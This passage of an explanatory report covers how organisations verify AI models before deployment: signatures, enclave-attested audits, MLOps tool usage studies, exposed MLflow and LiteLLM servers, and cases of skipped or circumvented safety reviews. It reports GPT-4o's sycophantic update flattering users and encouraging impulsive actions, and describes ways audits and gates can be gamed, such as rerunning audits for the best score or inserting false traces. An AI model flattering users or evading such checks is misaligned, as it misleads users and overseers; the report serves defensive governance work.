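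Even this check would accept an old model with a valid signature. If the bank withdrew version 5 because of a safety problem, that version's signature would still match its files. The bank can prevent this by naming the exact fingerprint it expects. The check also runs only once, at the start, so the bank has to stop other programs on the same machine from changing the files afterwards.

### What a valid signature proves

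A signature proves that someone with a particular login or key signed a set of files, and that nobody has changed them since. A signed test result likewise proves who vouched for it. If a bank employee writes ten easy questions and signs a perfect score, the signature is valid, even if the employee never ran the test.

The signed model also may not be the one that people run. Google (2025) said the purpose of model signing is to let users verify that an application's model is "exactly the model that was created by the developers". But many people run a quantized copy, which stores the weights with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. The copy has different files, so it has a different fingerprint. Signing the copy shows who made it, but not that its maker started from the original and changed nothing else.

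An outsider could check a compressed copy of a model by repeating the conversion and comparing fingerprints. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) looked for the information this requires in 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The original weights and other inputs were available for up to 148 of the collections, but none fully described the software environment that had produced the copy, and the file format has no field for it.

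Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four collections. Using only the published description, they matched one exactly. They matched seven on a common type of processor after adding two missing details: the compression used for each part of the model and a setting that affects how the software rounds numbers. Better records could therefore solve much of the problem. An easier solution for the bank's own chatbot is to compress the model first, then test and sign the compressed files it will deploy.

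### More signing than checking

Signing models is spreading faster than checking their signatures. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF says it has also integrated the signing format into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data. Kliukovkin found that enforcement "remains manual" when a platform downloads a model. Red Hat distributes a tool that adds a signature check to Kubernetes, but an administrator has to select the programs it applies to. Nobody seems to have counted how many models in use are signed, or how many companies refuse unsigned models.

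### Tests inside protected hardware

If an outsider doesn't trust the bank to run a test honestly, the bank can run it in an enclave (also called a trusted execution environment), a protected part of a computer that the machine's operator cannot read or change. The chip signs a report containing the hash of the software that started in the enclave. The outsider compares this hash with that of the approved test program and checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate. If the program also puts the hash of the model and the result in the report, the outsider has evidence that the approved program produced that result on that model.

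In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) built such a system with Intel's SGX enclaves. A short program measures a property of the model, such as its accuracy or the gap between groups in its predictions, and the chip signs the result. The bank could then prove a fairness score to a regulator without handing over the credit model or its customers' data. Duddu and colleagues write that attestation guarantees "the computations done, not their correctness", so it does not show that the test data are suitable, but an outside body can certify that separately.

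The experiments used six models with between 12,000 and 14.7 million parameters, all tiny compared with the model behind a chatbot. Signing an accuracy result added at most 0.35% to the time the test took when already running in an enclave, a figure that excludes the overhead of the enclave itself. Signing every answer separately added far more, between 39% and almost 4,000%. The chip's signature took only about 30 milliseconds, but that is a large relative increase because such small models answer almost instantly.

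*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model using a process designed for parties that don't trust each other. The auditor sends encrypted test questions to the enclave, and the developer sends the encrypted model. The enclave runs the test and publishes only an overall score and the fingerprints of the model and test in a public log. This keeps the weights from the auditor and the questions from the developer. When a customer later uses the model in another enclave, that enclave checks the model's fingerprint against the log before answering.

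The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, in AWS's Nitro Enclaves. These enclaves had no access to graphics chips, so the model ran on ordinary processors in a compressed form. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests and compared several set-ups:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Correct on knowledge questions | Toxic answers |
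|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| Four cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| Graphics chip, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

Running the test in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on the graphics chip, mostly because the enclave test used ordinary processors. The enclave itself reduced the speed by only about a tenth, but it needed a larger machine, which doubled the hourly price.

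The difference between the toxicity scores could be luck, since 2.4% of 500 prompts is 12 answers and 2.6% is 13. A developer could exploit this variation by repeating the audit and publishing only the best score. The public log should reveal repeated attempts, but Schnabl and colleagues exclude attacks that block communication, so the machine's operator might be able to keep a bad result from reaching the log.

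The design lets a developer have a compressed copy of a model audited and then deploy the full model, with a signed record that the copy was made from it. In the experiment, their accuracy scores differed by 7.5 percentage points, partly because the scoring program could not read some of the compressed model's answers. An outsider would have proof only of the compressed copy's score. For a safety requirement with a fixed pass mark, the developer should have to test the files it deploys.

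### Costs on newer chips

Newer graphics chips have a built-in protected mode with far less overhead than the earlier 48-fold figure. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran a model with 229 billion parameters on NVIDIA's B200 chips with protection on and off. Protection reduced the amount of text the model could process by about 1.5% on four chips and 3% on eight. With badly configured software, the loss was 30–40%. Calculations were barely slower, and most of the slowdown came from encrypting traffic between the chips and sending them commands.

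Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company, but their result is fairly convincing because they compared the two modes on the same machine. They didn't measure how long it takes to produce an attestation or test whether the protection could withstand an attack. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) also found usable speeds on an older NVIDIA chip, although the larger of the two models tested reached its capacity sooner with the protection on. Schnabl and colleagues had expected protected graphics chips to cut the cost of an audit to about five times the normal cost. It could now be much lower, so cost is becoming a weak reason for a large bank to refuse an audit.

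### Records of how a model was made

A test result doesn't show where a model came from. If a regulator requires the bank to leave certain customer data out of training, checking compliance requires evidence from earlier in the process. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) presents a system that signs a record at each step from data preparation to deployment. Each record includes hashes of the step's input and output files and of the records of earlier steps, so a missing or altered step breaks the chain of hashes. The researchers, who work at Intel, connected the system to Kubeflow, an open-source MLOps platform, and used Intel's enclaves and Sigstore's log.

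They tested the prototype while adapting BERT, an older language model, and two models of about two billion parameters that rank search results. In preliminary tests, it added less than 8% to training time. The prototype could not attest work on graphics chips, where companies do most large-scale training. Asad and Grunseid's figure of 10–13% for training on eight protected chips gives some idea of what the overhead might be today, though it doesn't include keeping the records. *Training Witnesses* (2026) reports a system that detects tampering with training data for language models of up to two billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models.

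### Trust in chips and keys

An enclave lets an outsider rely less on the bank's honesty, but the outsider must then rely more on the chip maker. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the evidence is only as strong as the enclave's design, the maker's attestation service and an up-to-date list of approved software. If attackers extract a chip's signing key, they can sign results for tests that never ran. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype used AWS for both the enclave and the cloud service, so it gave no protection to anyone who distrusted AWS.

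Researchers disagree about how to treat attackers with physical access to the machine. Schnabl and colleagues rely on encrypted memory to stop them. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that enclaves are not secure by design against physical attack and that users must assess the machine's surroundings separately. Spoczynski and colleagues leave such attacks out of their analysis. The survey's view seems safer here, because a bank that runs the enclave in its own server room is the party the regulator wants to check. A machine at an independent cloud company would give better evidence.

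Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several makers, so that outsiders can choose which result to trust. This makes a result harder to fake but increases the risk of a leak, because a flaw in any one chip could expose the model or the secret questions.

With ordinary signatures, people hold the signing keys, so separation of duties has to cover the keys too. The engineer who trained version 7 must not be able to sign its test result. With an enclave, no employee needs to hold the signing key, but somebody still decides which test programs are approved. In Duddu and colleagues' prototype, the list of approved programs was written into the checking software. If whoever controls that list approves a useless test, the chip will still sign the result.

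### Prompts, filters and hosted models

According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), companies commonly sign a model's weights but not its templates and configuration files, because developers expect to keep editing those. The attack in that study succeeded through the unsigned files. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs would have prevented the attack.

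For the bank, the bundle would have to include the system prompt, adapters, a fingerprint of the loan documents and any filter settings not in a separate gateway. Each prompt edit would then need a new signature, and also a new test if the gate requires a test result for the bundle. Developers may find this irritating.

The complaints team has a harder problem because it uses a hosted model and never receives files to fingerprint, so only the provider can supply the evidence. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the model's fingerprint and the audit score. Duddu and colleagues suggest having the chip attest once to a key that the enclave then uses to sign each answer, which is quicker than getting a new attestation from the chip every time.

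Other researchers are trying to avoid running the whole model in an enclave. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes experiments with models of 3 to 14 billion parameters in which an enclave checks calculations done on an ordinary graphics chip. Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust a chip maker, but they are slow. Duddu and colleagues cite an experiment in which it took 72 seconds to train a very simple model for one pass through about 260,000 records and produce the proof. With any of these methods, the provider has to build the proof into its service, and the bank can't add it from outside.

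## What field studies and security records show about practice

Researchers who build a deployment gate for an experiment turn it on, but a company with a deadline may never do so. Evidence of what teams normally do comes instead from their published code, surveys, and internet scans for publicly accessible servers. Government agencies and security companies also record attacks on such servers, including attacks on MLflow's model registry in August 2026.

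### Testing tools in public projects

Zampetti, Stocchetti and colleagues (2026), in *How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?*, studied how public GitHub projects use eight open-source MLOps tools. GitHub's lists of projects that depend on these tools had 53,925 entries. The researchers removed tutorials, projects not written in Python, and projects with fewer than ten stars, which left 1,557 entries. They found at least one of the tools in use in 969 projects.

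| Tool | Main purpose | Projects using it | Projects running it in a GitHub pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights & Biases | Experiment tracking | 447 | 2 |
| MLflow | Experiment tracking, registry | 400 | 8 |
| Prefect | Defining and running pipelines | 79 | 10 |
| Evidently AI | Testing and monitoring | 23 | 1 |
| BentoML | Deployment | 22 | 1 |
| Metaflow | Defining and running pipelines | 18 | 0 |
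| Kedro | Defining and running pipelines | 15 | 2 |
| Deepchecks | Testing and monitoring | 5 | 0 |

Experiment tracking means recording the settings and results of training runs so that people can compare them. Far more of these projects track experiments than use specialised tools to test a model or to watch for drift, a change in incoming data that can make a model less accurate. Even among projects that used MLflow, 189 used its training features, nine used it to validate a model and five used it to deploy one.

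These figures probably understate how much teams test, because a team can test a model with a few lines of its own code, which the study would not have counted. But in the pipelines defined with Prefect, 21 projects had a training step, 14 had a deployment step and only 11 had a validation step. At least three projects therefore deployed models through Prefect without validating them there, though they may have validated them elsewhere.

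Only 24 of the 969 projects ran any of the eight tools in a GitHub pipeline, where a deployment gate would normally be. One of those projects analyses the sentiment of YouTube comments, and its pipeline runs a script that moves a model version to MLflow's "Production" stage. The stage is evidence that the script ran, but a model can reach it without anyone having looked at it. An auditor at a bank would also have to ask whether a person or a program sets the status in the bank's registry.

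Zampetti and colleagues think effort explains much of the pattern. A developer can add experiment tracking with a few lines of code, while a pipeline tool may require reorganising the whole project. Tracking also helps the developer immediately, but a gate mostly helps other people, and the developer notices it most when it stops a release.

### Fairness tests that leave no record

A company that runs a test but doesn't save the result may have nothing to show an auditor. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, looked for such records in 85 public projects. They chose projects that showed some concern for fairness, privacy, security or explaining a model's decisions, so the developers were probably more careful than most.

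Tools for explaining decisions appeared in 47 projects, privacy tools in 26, fairness tools in 14 and security tools in three. Privacy tools nevertheless accounted for 5,120 of the 5,733 calls to specialised libraries. Only about 6% of the projects used tools for more than one of these purposes.

Foalem and colleagues then classified a sample of 340 of the projects' 2,937 logging statements, the lines of code that write to a log. Most of them, 249, recorded general messages such as debugging information. Another 48 recorded training settings, 17 performance measures such as accuracy, and 15 model weights. The purpose of the remaining 11 was unclear. The researchers found no statement that recorded a fairness, privacy or explanation result.

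They conclude that practitioners do not log such results, which is slightly too strong. By the rule of three, finding none in a sample of 340 is compatible with a true share of up to about 0.9%, or roughly 26 of the 2,937 statements. The sample included only 22 statements that used MLflow, and finding none among those would be unsurprising even if one in ten MLflow statements recorded a fairness score. Developers may also have saved results in a notebook or a report, where the study did not look.

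Still, the finding points to a practical problem for the bank. Its pipeline could calculate the gap between two groups' approval rates, compare it with the limit and release version 7 without storing the number. The gate would have worked that day, but if a refused applicant complained a year later, the bank could not show what the pipeline had measured, only that it ran.

### From public code to companies

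Open-source projects may be a poor guide to practice at banks. Many never serve customers, and a student who publishes thesis code has no live model to monitor. A bank has regulators, internal auditors and customers who can sue, and it keeps its pipelines private. Zampetti and colleagues warn that public projects may not reflect the maturity of private systems, and they plan interviews and surveys in industry.

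The rates in public code are therefore weak evidence of what share of companies test their models. The reasons for those rates are more likely to apply to companies. Companies use many of the same tools, validation is optional in those tools, and a developer at a bank also has to spend time on it that could go into the product. However, a bank also has someone who can require developers to validate their models.

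### What practitioners report

Surveys could show whether anyone insists on these requirements, but the available ones are small. Foalem and colleagues also sent practitioners a questionnaire and got 22 responses, a participation rate of 0.8%. The percentages are unreliable because so few people replied, and those who did were probably more likely to care about the subject.

Twelve people answered a question on whether their logging supported responsible AI. One wrote "In no way, because the top-down commitment is missing." Another said their organisation was committed to good audit practice and intended to improve its logging soon. A third logged only system events, to fix performance problems and look for data leaks. These comments can't show how common each situation is, but a better tool would not fix the lack of top-down commitment in the first.

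Stated priorities can also be far from what is in the code. Questionnaire respondents named security and safety more often than any other principle they implement, with nine of the 22 choosing it, yet only three of the 85 projects used a library for it. The respondents may not be the people behind those projects, and a team can secure a model without such a library. Even so, a regulator should be wary of a questionnaire in which companies rate their own controls.

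It is also hard to tell from reviews of the research what companies do. Prototypes outnumbered trials in real use among the 44 studies that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed, but the selection rules may have skewed that balance, because a study had to offer a method, tool, process or similar contribution to qualify. A study that only counted how often companies skip approvals might have been excluded.

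The two people who chose the studies also often disagreed. Researchers measure such agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*observed agreement* − *agreement expected by chance*) / (1 − *agreement expected by chance*)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The reviewers' kappa was 0.43 when they judged titles and summaries and 0.28 when they read 455 papers in full, of which they eventually accepted 29. The other 15 studies came from later searches. If each reviewer had accepted about 29 papers, a kappa of 0.28 would mean they disagreed on about 39, more than the number they accepted. They settled the conflicts by discussion, but another pair might well have chosen a noticeably different list.

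The review also wrongly says that Zampetti and colleagues analysed 53,925 repositories. That is the number of entries before filtering, about 56 times the number they analysed. The broad finding still holds, but there is much less evidence for it than the review suggests.

The review by Nirujan and colleagues is more useful on why teams stop using checks after release. It cites Leest and colleagues (2026), who found that badly adjusted monitoring produces many alarms with little indication of what to do about them. Some teams then ignore the alarms or turn the monitoring off. This gives some support to the worry that false alarms lead people to override a gate, although an alarm that engineers can ignore is less disruptive than a blocked release.

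Monitoring a model's decisions can also be difficult because the correct answer arrives late or never. If a hospital treats a patient whom a model flagged as high-risk and the patient stays well, nobody knows whether the model was right. Similarly, a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, so it can't fully check its credit model's refusals, however good its software is.

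Few of the reviewed studies describe a concrete way to assign responsibility for a decision such as approving a model. Engineers, business managers and compliance staff often share the work, and it may be unclear who should write a requirement and who should maintain the check for it. A technical team may also judge a model by its average accuracy, while a business manager judges the same model by individual decisions near the threshold. The bank's approval would therefore mean more if the form listed what each person was approving.

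Published advice rarely covers the permissions that make an approval binding. Of the 103 practitioner sources that Amou Najafabadi and colleagues reviewed, nine recommended automatically restoring the old model when a new one performs worse. Only three recommended separate accounts for development, testing and production, which would help a bank stop engineers from bypassing the pipeline when they deploy models. The review may undercount advice about people and approvals because the researchers excluded a category on processes and stakeholders as too far from their topic.

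None of these studies measures how often companies skip a required check.

### Outside approval of ordinary software

The best-known figures on approvals come from ordinary software. DORA, a research programme on software delivery that Google now runs, surveyed roughly 1,000 people for its 2019 report. Respondents whose organisations required someone outside the team, such as a committee or a senior manager, to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely as other respondents to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA found no evidence that this formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

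The first result follows partly from how DORA measured performance. Its measures included how often a team releases software and how long a change takes to reach users, and waiting for a committee worsens both almost by definition. The second result is more interesting, because companies accept the delay mainly in the hope of having fewer failures.

However, the survey recorded what people said about their own organisations at one point in time, so it can't show that the committees were useless. A company may set up a committee because its releases keep failing, and companies with fragile or dangerous systems are more likely to require outside approval. Either pattern would hide a real benefit from the committees. The survey also defined a failed change as one that disrupted the service and needed fixing, so a credit model that ran perfectly but discriminated against applicants would not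 count.

DORA recommends that a colleague review each change while the team is still working on it, with automated tests to catch problems. This is compatible with separation of duties. It suggests that at the bank, a colleague who understands the chatbot may catch more than a monthly committee that reads a summary. It applies less to legal questions, where the team's engineers may all miss the same problems.

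### Attacks on MLflow in 2026

A model's approval is only as reliable as the server that stores it, no matter who gave the approval. MLflow's registry can send webhooks, which automatically notify another program of a change and are useful for enforcement. One user had asked MLflow for a way to start a GitHub pipeline when somebody tags a version as "Production", and Zampetti and colleagues cite the lack of such a link as a possible reason so few projects ran MLflow in their pipelines.

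In August 2026 attackers exploited a flaw in this feature that let outsiders make the MLflow server fetch information from inside a company's network and hand it over. MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), the official public record of the flaw, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Arghire's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* reports that the attackers used the flaw to steal cloud credentials, the passwords and keys that give programs access to cloud services. The security company watchTowr saw the first attacks within hours of the flaw receiving its CVE number.

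The record appeared on 17 August, and two days later the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. CISA gave federal agencies two weeks to install the fix. That would be quick for many organisations, but attackers were already using the flaw.

The attacks depended on MLflow running without a login, which is its default. MITRE's first description covered every version before 3.15.0, which contains the fix. According to the revised description in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), the affected versions start at 3.3.0, and the feature was open without credentials unless someone had switched on the login. A team that installed MLflow and kept the default settings could therefore have been exposed. Upgrading fixes the flaw but does not switch on the login.

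A few months earlier, switching on the login would not have been enough. CrowdSec's *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)* (2026) describes another flaw, in which MLflow required a password on its web page but left some other functions open. Outsiders could use these to start and cancel jobs, read the results, and insert false traces, which are records of how an AI application handled a request. An administrator who saw the login page would reasonably have assumed it protected the whole server.

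False traces directly threaten a deployment gate because teams use traces to judge whether an application behaves properly. If the bank's gate calculated a safety score from traces, an attacker could use false ones to change the score without touching the model, the test or the approval, and the gate would release version 7 while still following its rules.

MLflow's developers fixed this second flaw in February 2026, but the public record of it appeared only in May. CrowdSec, which sells protection against such attacks, began looking for them in late June and recorded the first on 20 July. It then counted 352 signs of attack from 129 internet addresses in 17 days. CrowdSec doesn't say how many of these attempts succeeded, and its figures would not include any made before late June.

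The attackers appear to have had little interest in models. CrowdSec classed 79% of the attempts as efforts to take over the machine, 17% as preparation for ransomware and 5% as data theft. About a third of the targets were small offices, which CrowdSec takes to mean servers set up for a single project. Such a server and any models on it may well be missing from the company's list of systems.

### Servers open to the internet

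The number of companies at risk is hard to establish. Bitsight's *Lfprojects Mlflow Global Footprint*, which draws on the security company's scans of the whole internet, lists about 1,300 observations of MLflow servers but doesn't say how many require a login. Nearly 97% fall under "technology", partly because Bitsight often attributes a server to the cloud company that owns the machine, so the table doesn't show how many belong to banks or hospitals. 404 Media's *Thousands of Internal AI Training Datasets, Tools Exposed to Anyone* reports that some of the exposed machine-learning tools a researcher found belonged to large technology companies.

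Counts for AI software in general are much higher. Censys (2026), another company that scans the internet, found more than 294,000 addresses running one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. *InferD* (2026) cites a separate study that found 320,102 language-model services open to the internet, often without a login. The two counts cover different software and probably overlap, so adding them would be a mistake.

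Some of these servers are also honeypots, fake servers that security researchers set up to attract and study attackers. *InferD* itself describes one for AI services. Honeypots can greatly inflate the counts. According to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026), the security company Wiz found 3,074 servers running LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway, in February. In August it found more than 85,000, but believed that most were honeypots or test systems. Censys, by comparison, reports that the number of exposed LiteLLM servers roughly doubled over nine months.

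The February scan is more informative because Wiz also checked whether the gateways were protected. Of the 3,074 gateways, 294 accepted the example administrator key from LiteLLM's setup guide. Nobody had set a key at 191 of these, so any key would have worked, and the other 103 had kept the example key.

A bank that uses such a gateway to limit its staff's use of AI could lose those limits. An administrator can read the gateway's keys for model providers, and anyone who copies one could call the model directly, bypassing the gateway's filters and spending caps. The Hacker News also notes that LiteLLM's security policy excludes attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as not setting a key, which leaves this risk to the customer.

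Default settings strongly affect how many servers are open. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) tested exposed model servers with requests that carried no credentials. Ollama, which people often use to run models on their own computers, answered 309 of 384 requests. Ray Serve, which companies use to run models across many machines, answered one of 188. The study also found that, among other software, controls were broadly tighter in programs meant for production than in those meant for a developer's laptop.

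By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the same computer, but *InferD* explains that the instructions for sharing it with colleagues open it to the whole network. Ollama has no login of its own, and *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) notes that anyone who can reach an open server can use, add, copy or delete models. AWS and DigitalOcean both offer one-click ways to start Ollama. A bank employee could have a model running in the cloud within minutes, with no registry entry, and a stranger could then replace it.

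### Approval records on an exposed server

Servers that internet scans cannot find may be the bigger problem for approvals. Bitsight cannot see an MLflow server inside the bank's network, but if the server has no login, every employee who can reach it can edit its records. An engineer whose release is late has much more reason to mark version 7 as approved than an outside attacker who wants computing power.

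The August attacks are still relevant to approval records because stolen credentials could let an attacker get around an approval. Arghire reports stolen credentials but no altered approvals, and MITRE rates the flaw's direct effect on confidentiality as high and on data integrity as low. The attacker's next steps would depend on the stolen account's rights. If the bank's MLflow server could only read model files, a thief could copy the credit model. If it could also write to storage, the thief could replace version 7's files and leave the approval in place. With deployment rights, the thief could start an endpoint without going through the registry.

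After such an attack, the bank can't rely on the registry's own records to show that the registry wasn't altered, and the intruder may also have had access to any log that MLflow keeps on the same server. The bank could instead compare the fingerprint of the running files with the one in a signed test result, provided that the signing key was not on the MLflow server. It could also check the cloud provider's log to see which account started the endpoint and when.

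A bank that had kept neither its approvals nor its signing keys on separate systems before the attack would have to test the running model again. That is manageable for one chatbot, but having to retest several hundred models is a good reason to set up this separation from the start and to give the registry's account no deployment rights.

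## What case reports show about skipped and overridden checks

The people who attacked MLflow servers in August 2026 were outsiders looking for cloud credentials. Insiders don't need a software flaw to release a model without its check. A handful of public cases give some idea of how this happens, though the checks in them were mostly committees, staff reviews and contract terms, not deployment gates in software.

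### Bing's chatbot in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful new models. Microsoft said in 2023 that they had agreed on capability thresholds, and that a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or its use in another product. Microsoft also said that the board's processes dated from 2021 and that GPT-4 had gone through them.

The claim that Microsoft skipped this review comes mainly from Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024. In a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald, Kokotajlo said that Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not have the board's approval, so his account is second-hand. Microsoft seems to have made the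 decision to go ahead, and the Indian news site Madhyamam Online reports that OpenAI had advised against the test.

Microsoft's account has changed. Its spokesperson Frank Shaw first told the New York Times that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He also said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. According to Madhyamam Online, Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The confirmation shows which model Indian users were using, but it alone doesn't show that Microsoft skipped a required review. It is also unclear which body had authority to approve the test, since Microsoft had earlier traced the board's processes to 2021 and Shaw referred to a predecessor.

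Users noticed Bing's strange behaviour before the public knew that Microsoft had tested the chatbot. In February 2023 the new Bing declared its love for a New York Times columnist, and Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have seen similar behaviour months earlier. Kokotajlo said the safety board also learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not disclosing the India test at first, or what it had learned there. Even Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, found out informally, after a board meeting at which chief executive Sam Altman had not mentioned the test.

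Little seems to have changed as a direct result. Kokotajlo said the safety board did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new Bing more widely. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the India deployment among the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to briefly fire Altman in 2023.

OpenAI's safety reviews came up again in 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reports that she was one of three witnesses that day whose testimony suggested OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. In a recorded deposition shown to jurors, former chief technology officer Mira Murati said Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed the safety board's review, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam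 Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. The jury sided with OpenAI, and KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge dismissed Musk's claims, so the trial produced no ruling against OpenAI over its safety reviews.

A deployment gate could settle whether the board has reviewed a model. If an endpoint starts only with the board's signed approval for that exact model version, nobody has to rely on a colleague's memory. But Microsoft controlled Bing, so the gate would have had to be in Microsoft's systems, where its administrators could probably have overridden it. OpenAI could have had an independent say only by keeping control of the model files or the key that signs approvals.

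### A safety test that researchers forgot

In April 2024 a Microsoft research team in Beijing published an open-source model without a required safety test. Company policy required approval from the Deployment Safety Board before anyone published a model, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, which summarises a report by The Information. The team said it had "accidentally missed" the testing step. Microsoft noticed and removed the model within hours.

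A fail-closed gate suits this kind of mistake. Nobody seems to have wanted to avoid the test, so an upload tool that required a test result would have reminded the team in time. Taking the model down was a weaker remedy, because anyone who had downloaded it in those hours could keep using it.

### The change to Grok's system prompt

xAI, Musk's AI company, had a code review process for changes to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt that Grok used on the social network X without going through that process. As Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes, Grok then repeatedly brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users had asked about something else. The edit left the model's weights alone, so a registry that tracked only model files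 would not have recorded it.

The replies were public, so users saw them immediately. The next day, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and acknowledged that its review process "was circumvented in this incident," according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI did not name the person responsible or, as Engadget points out, say what had happened to the staff involved. Outsiders therefore have only xAI's word that no manager had approved the change.

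xAI reversed the edit and promised additional checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. This suggests that the old process relied at least partly on people choosing to follow it. Anderson's condition that a check must run every time would have required xAI to remove everyone's permission to edit the live prompt directly, and to let only the review system publish a change.

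The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier incident, in February. If both explanations are accurate, xAI knew in February that someone could change the prompt without permission and had not fully prevented it by May.

xAI's other response was to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where, according to the statement in VentureBeat, the public can review every change and comment on it. This makes it harder to leave a political instruction in the prompt unnoticed, provided that the published prompt is the one Grok uses. An outsider can't confirm that from GitHub alone. xAI would have to supply something like a signed statement linking Grok's answers to a particular version of the prompt.

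Soon after the 14 May edit, Grok questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust. The Decoder reports that xAI had not said whether the edit was the cause. A log of when each prompt was live would at least show whether the edit was still in use when Grok made those comments.

### A ChatGPT update that passed its tests

OpenAI had many checks in place when it released a faulty update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes automated tests of skills and behaviour, hands-on sessions with expert testers, safety tests that could block a release, and a trial with a small number of users. The blocking tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a release.

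The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The automated tests had generally looked good, and trial users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

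OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because of the positive reactions in the trial, and later said this was "the wrong call". It did not say who made the decision or how many testers had doubts.

The trial was a poor test of this fault. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and the trial also counted those ratings. If training had taught the model to win approval by agreeing with people, that would have improved its results in the trial. This is an example of Goodhart's law, even though nobody cheated. A larger trial with the same measure would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

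The rollout started on a Thursday and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User complaints also later exposed the faulty prompt instruction in Anthropic's coding tool.

A prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Companies need a quick way to change a prompt in an emergency, as OpenAI did that Sunday, but a harmful edit made just as quickly can reach everyone before anyone reviews it. A short automated test, with a human review the next day, would be a reasonable compromise.

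Afterwards OpenAI committed to treating issues such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even if it can't measure them exactly and user trials look good. Each launch now needs explicit approval of the model's behaviour. OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an early test phase for volunteers in some cases, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

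Under these rules the testers' doubts should count for more, but OpenAI did not explain how serious a doubt has to be, or whether a tester can stop a release. If the managers who want to launch also judge the doubts, they could easily reach the same decision again. A bank could adopt a stricter version in which any named tester can put the credit chatbot on hold, and only someone outside the product team can lift it, with a written reason. That would cause some unnecessary delays, but it would create a record of each disagreement.

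### Azure services for an Israeli defence unit

Microsoft's terms of service prohibit customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Those terms applied to the Israeli Ministry of Defense, which was buying cloud storage, language translation and other AI services from Microsoft. The limit was contractual, and Microsoft could enforce it only after learning of a breach.

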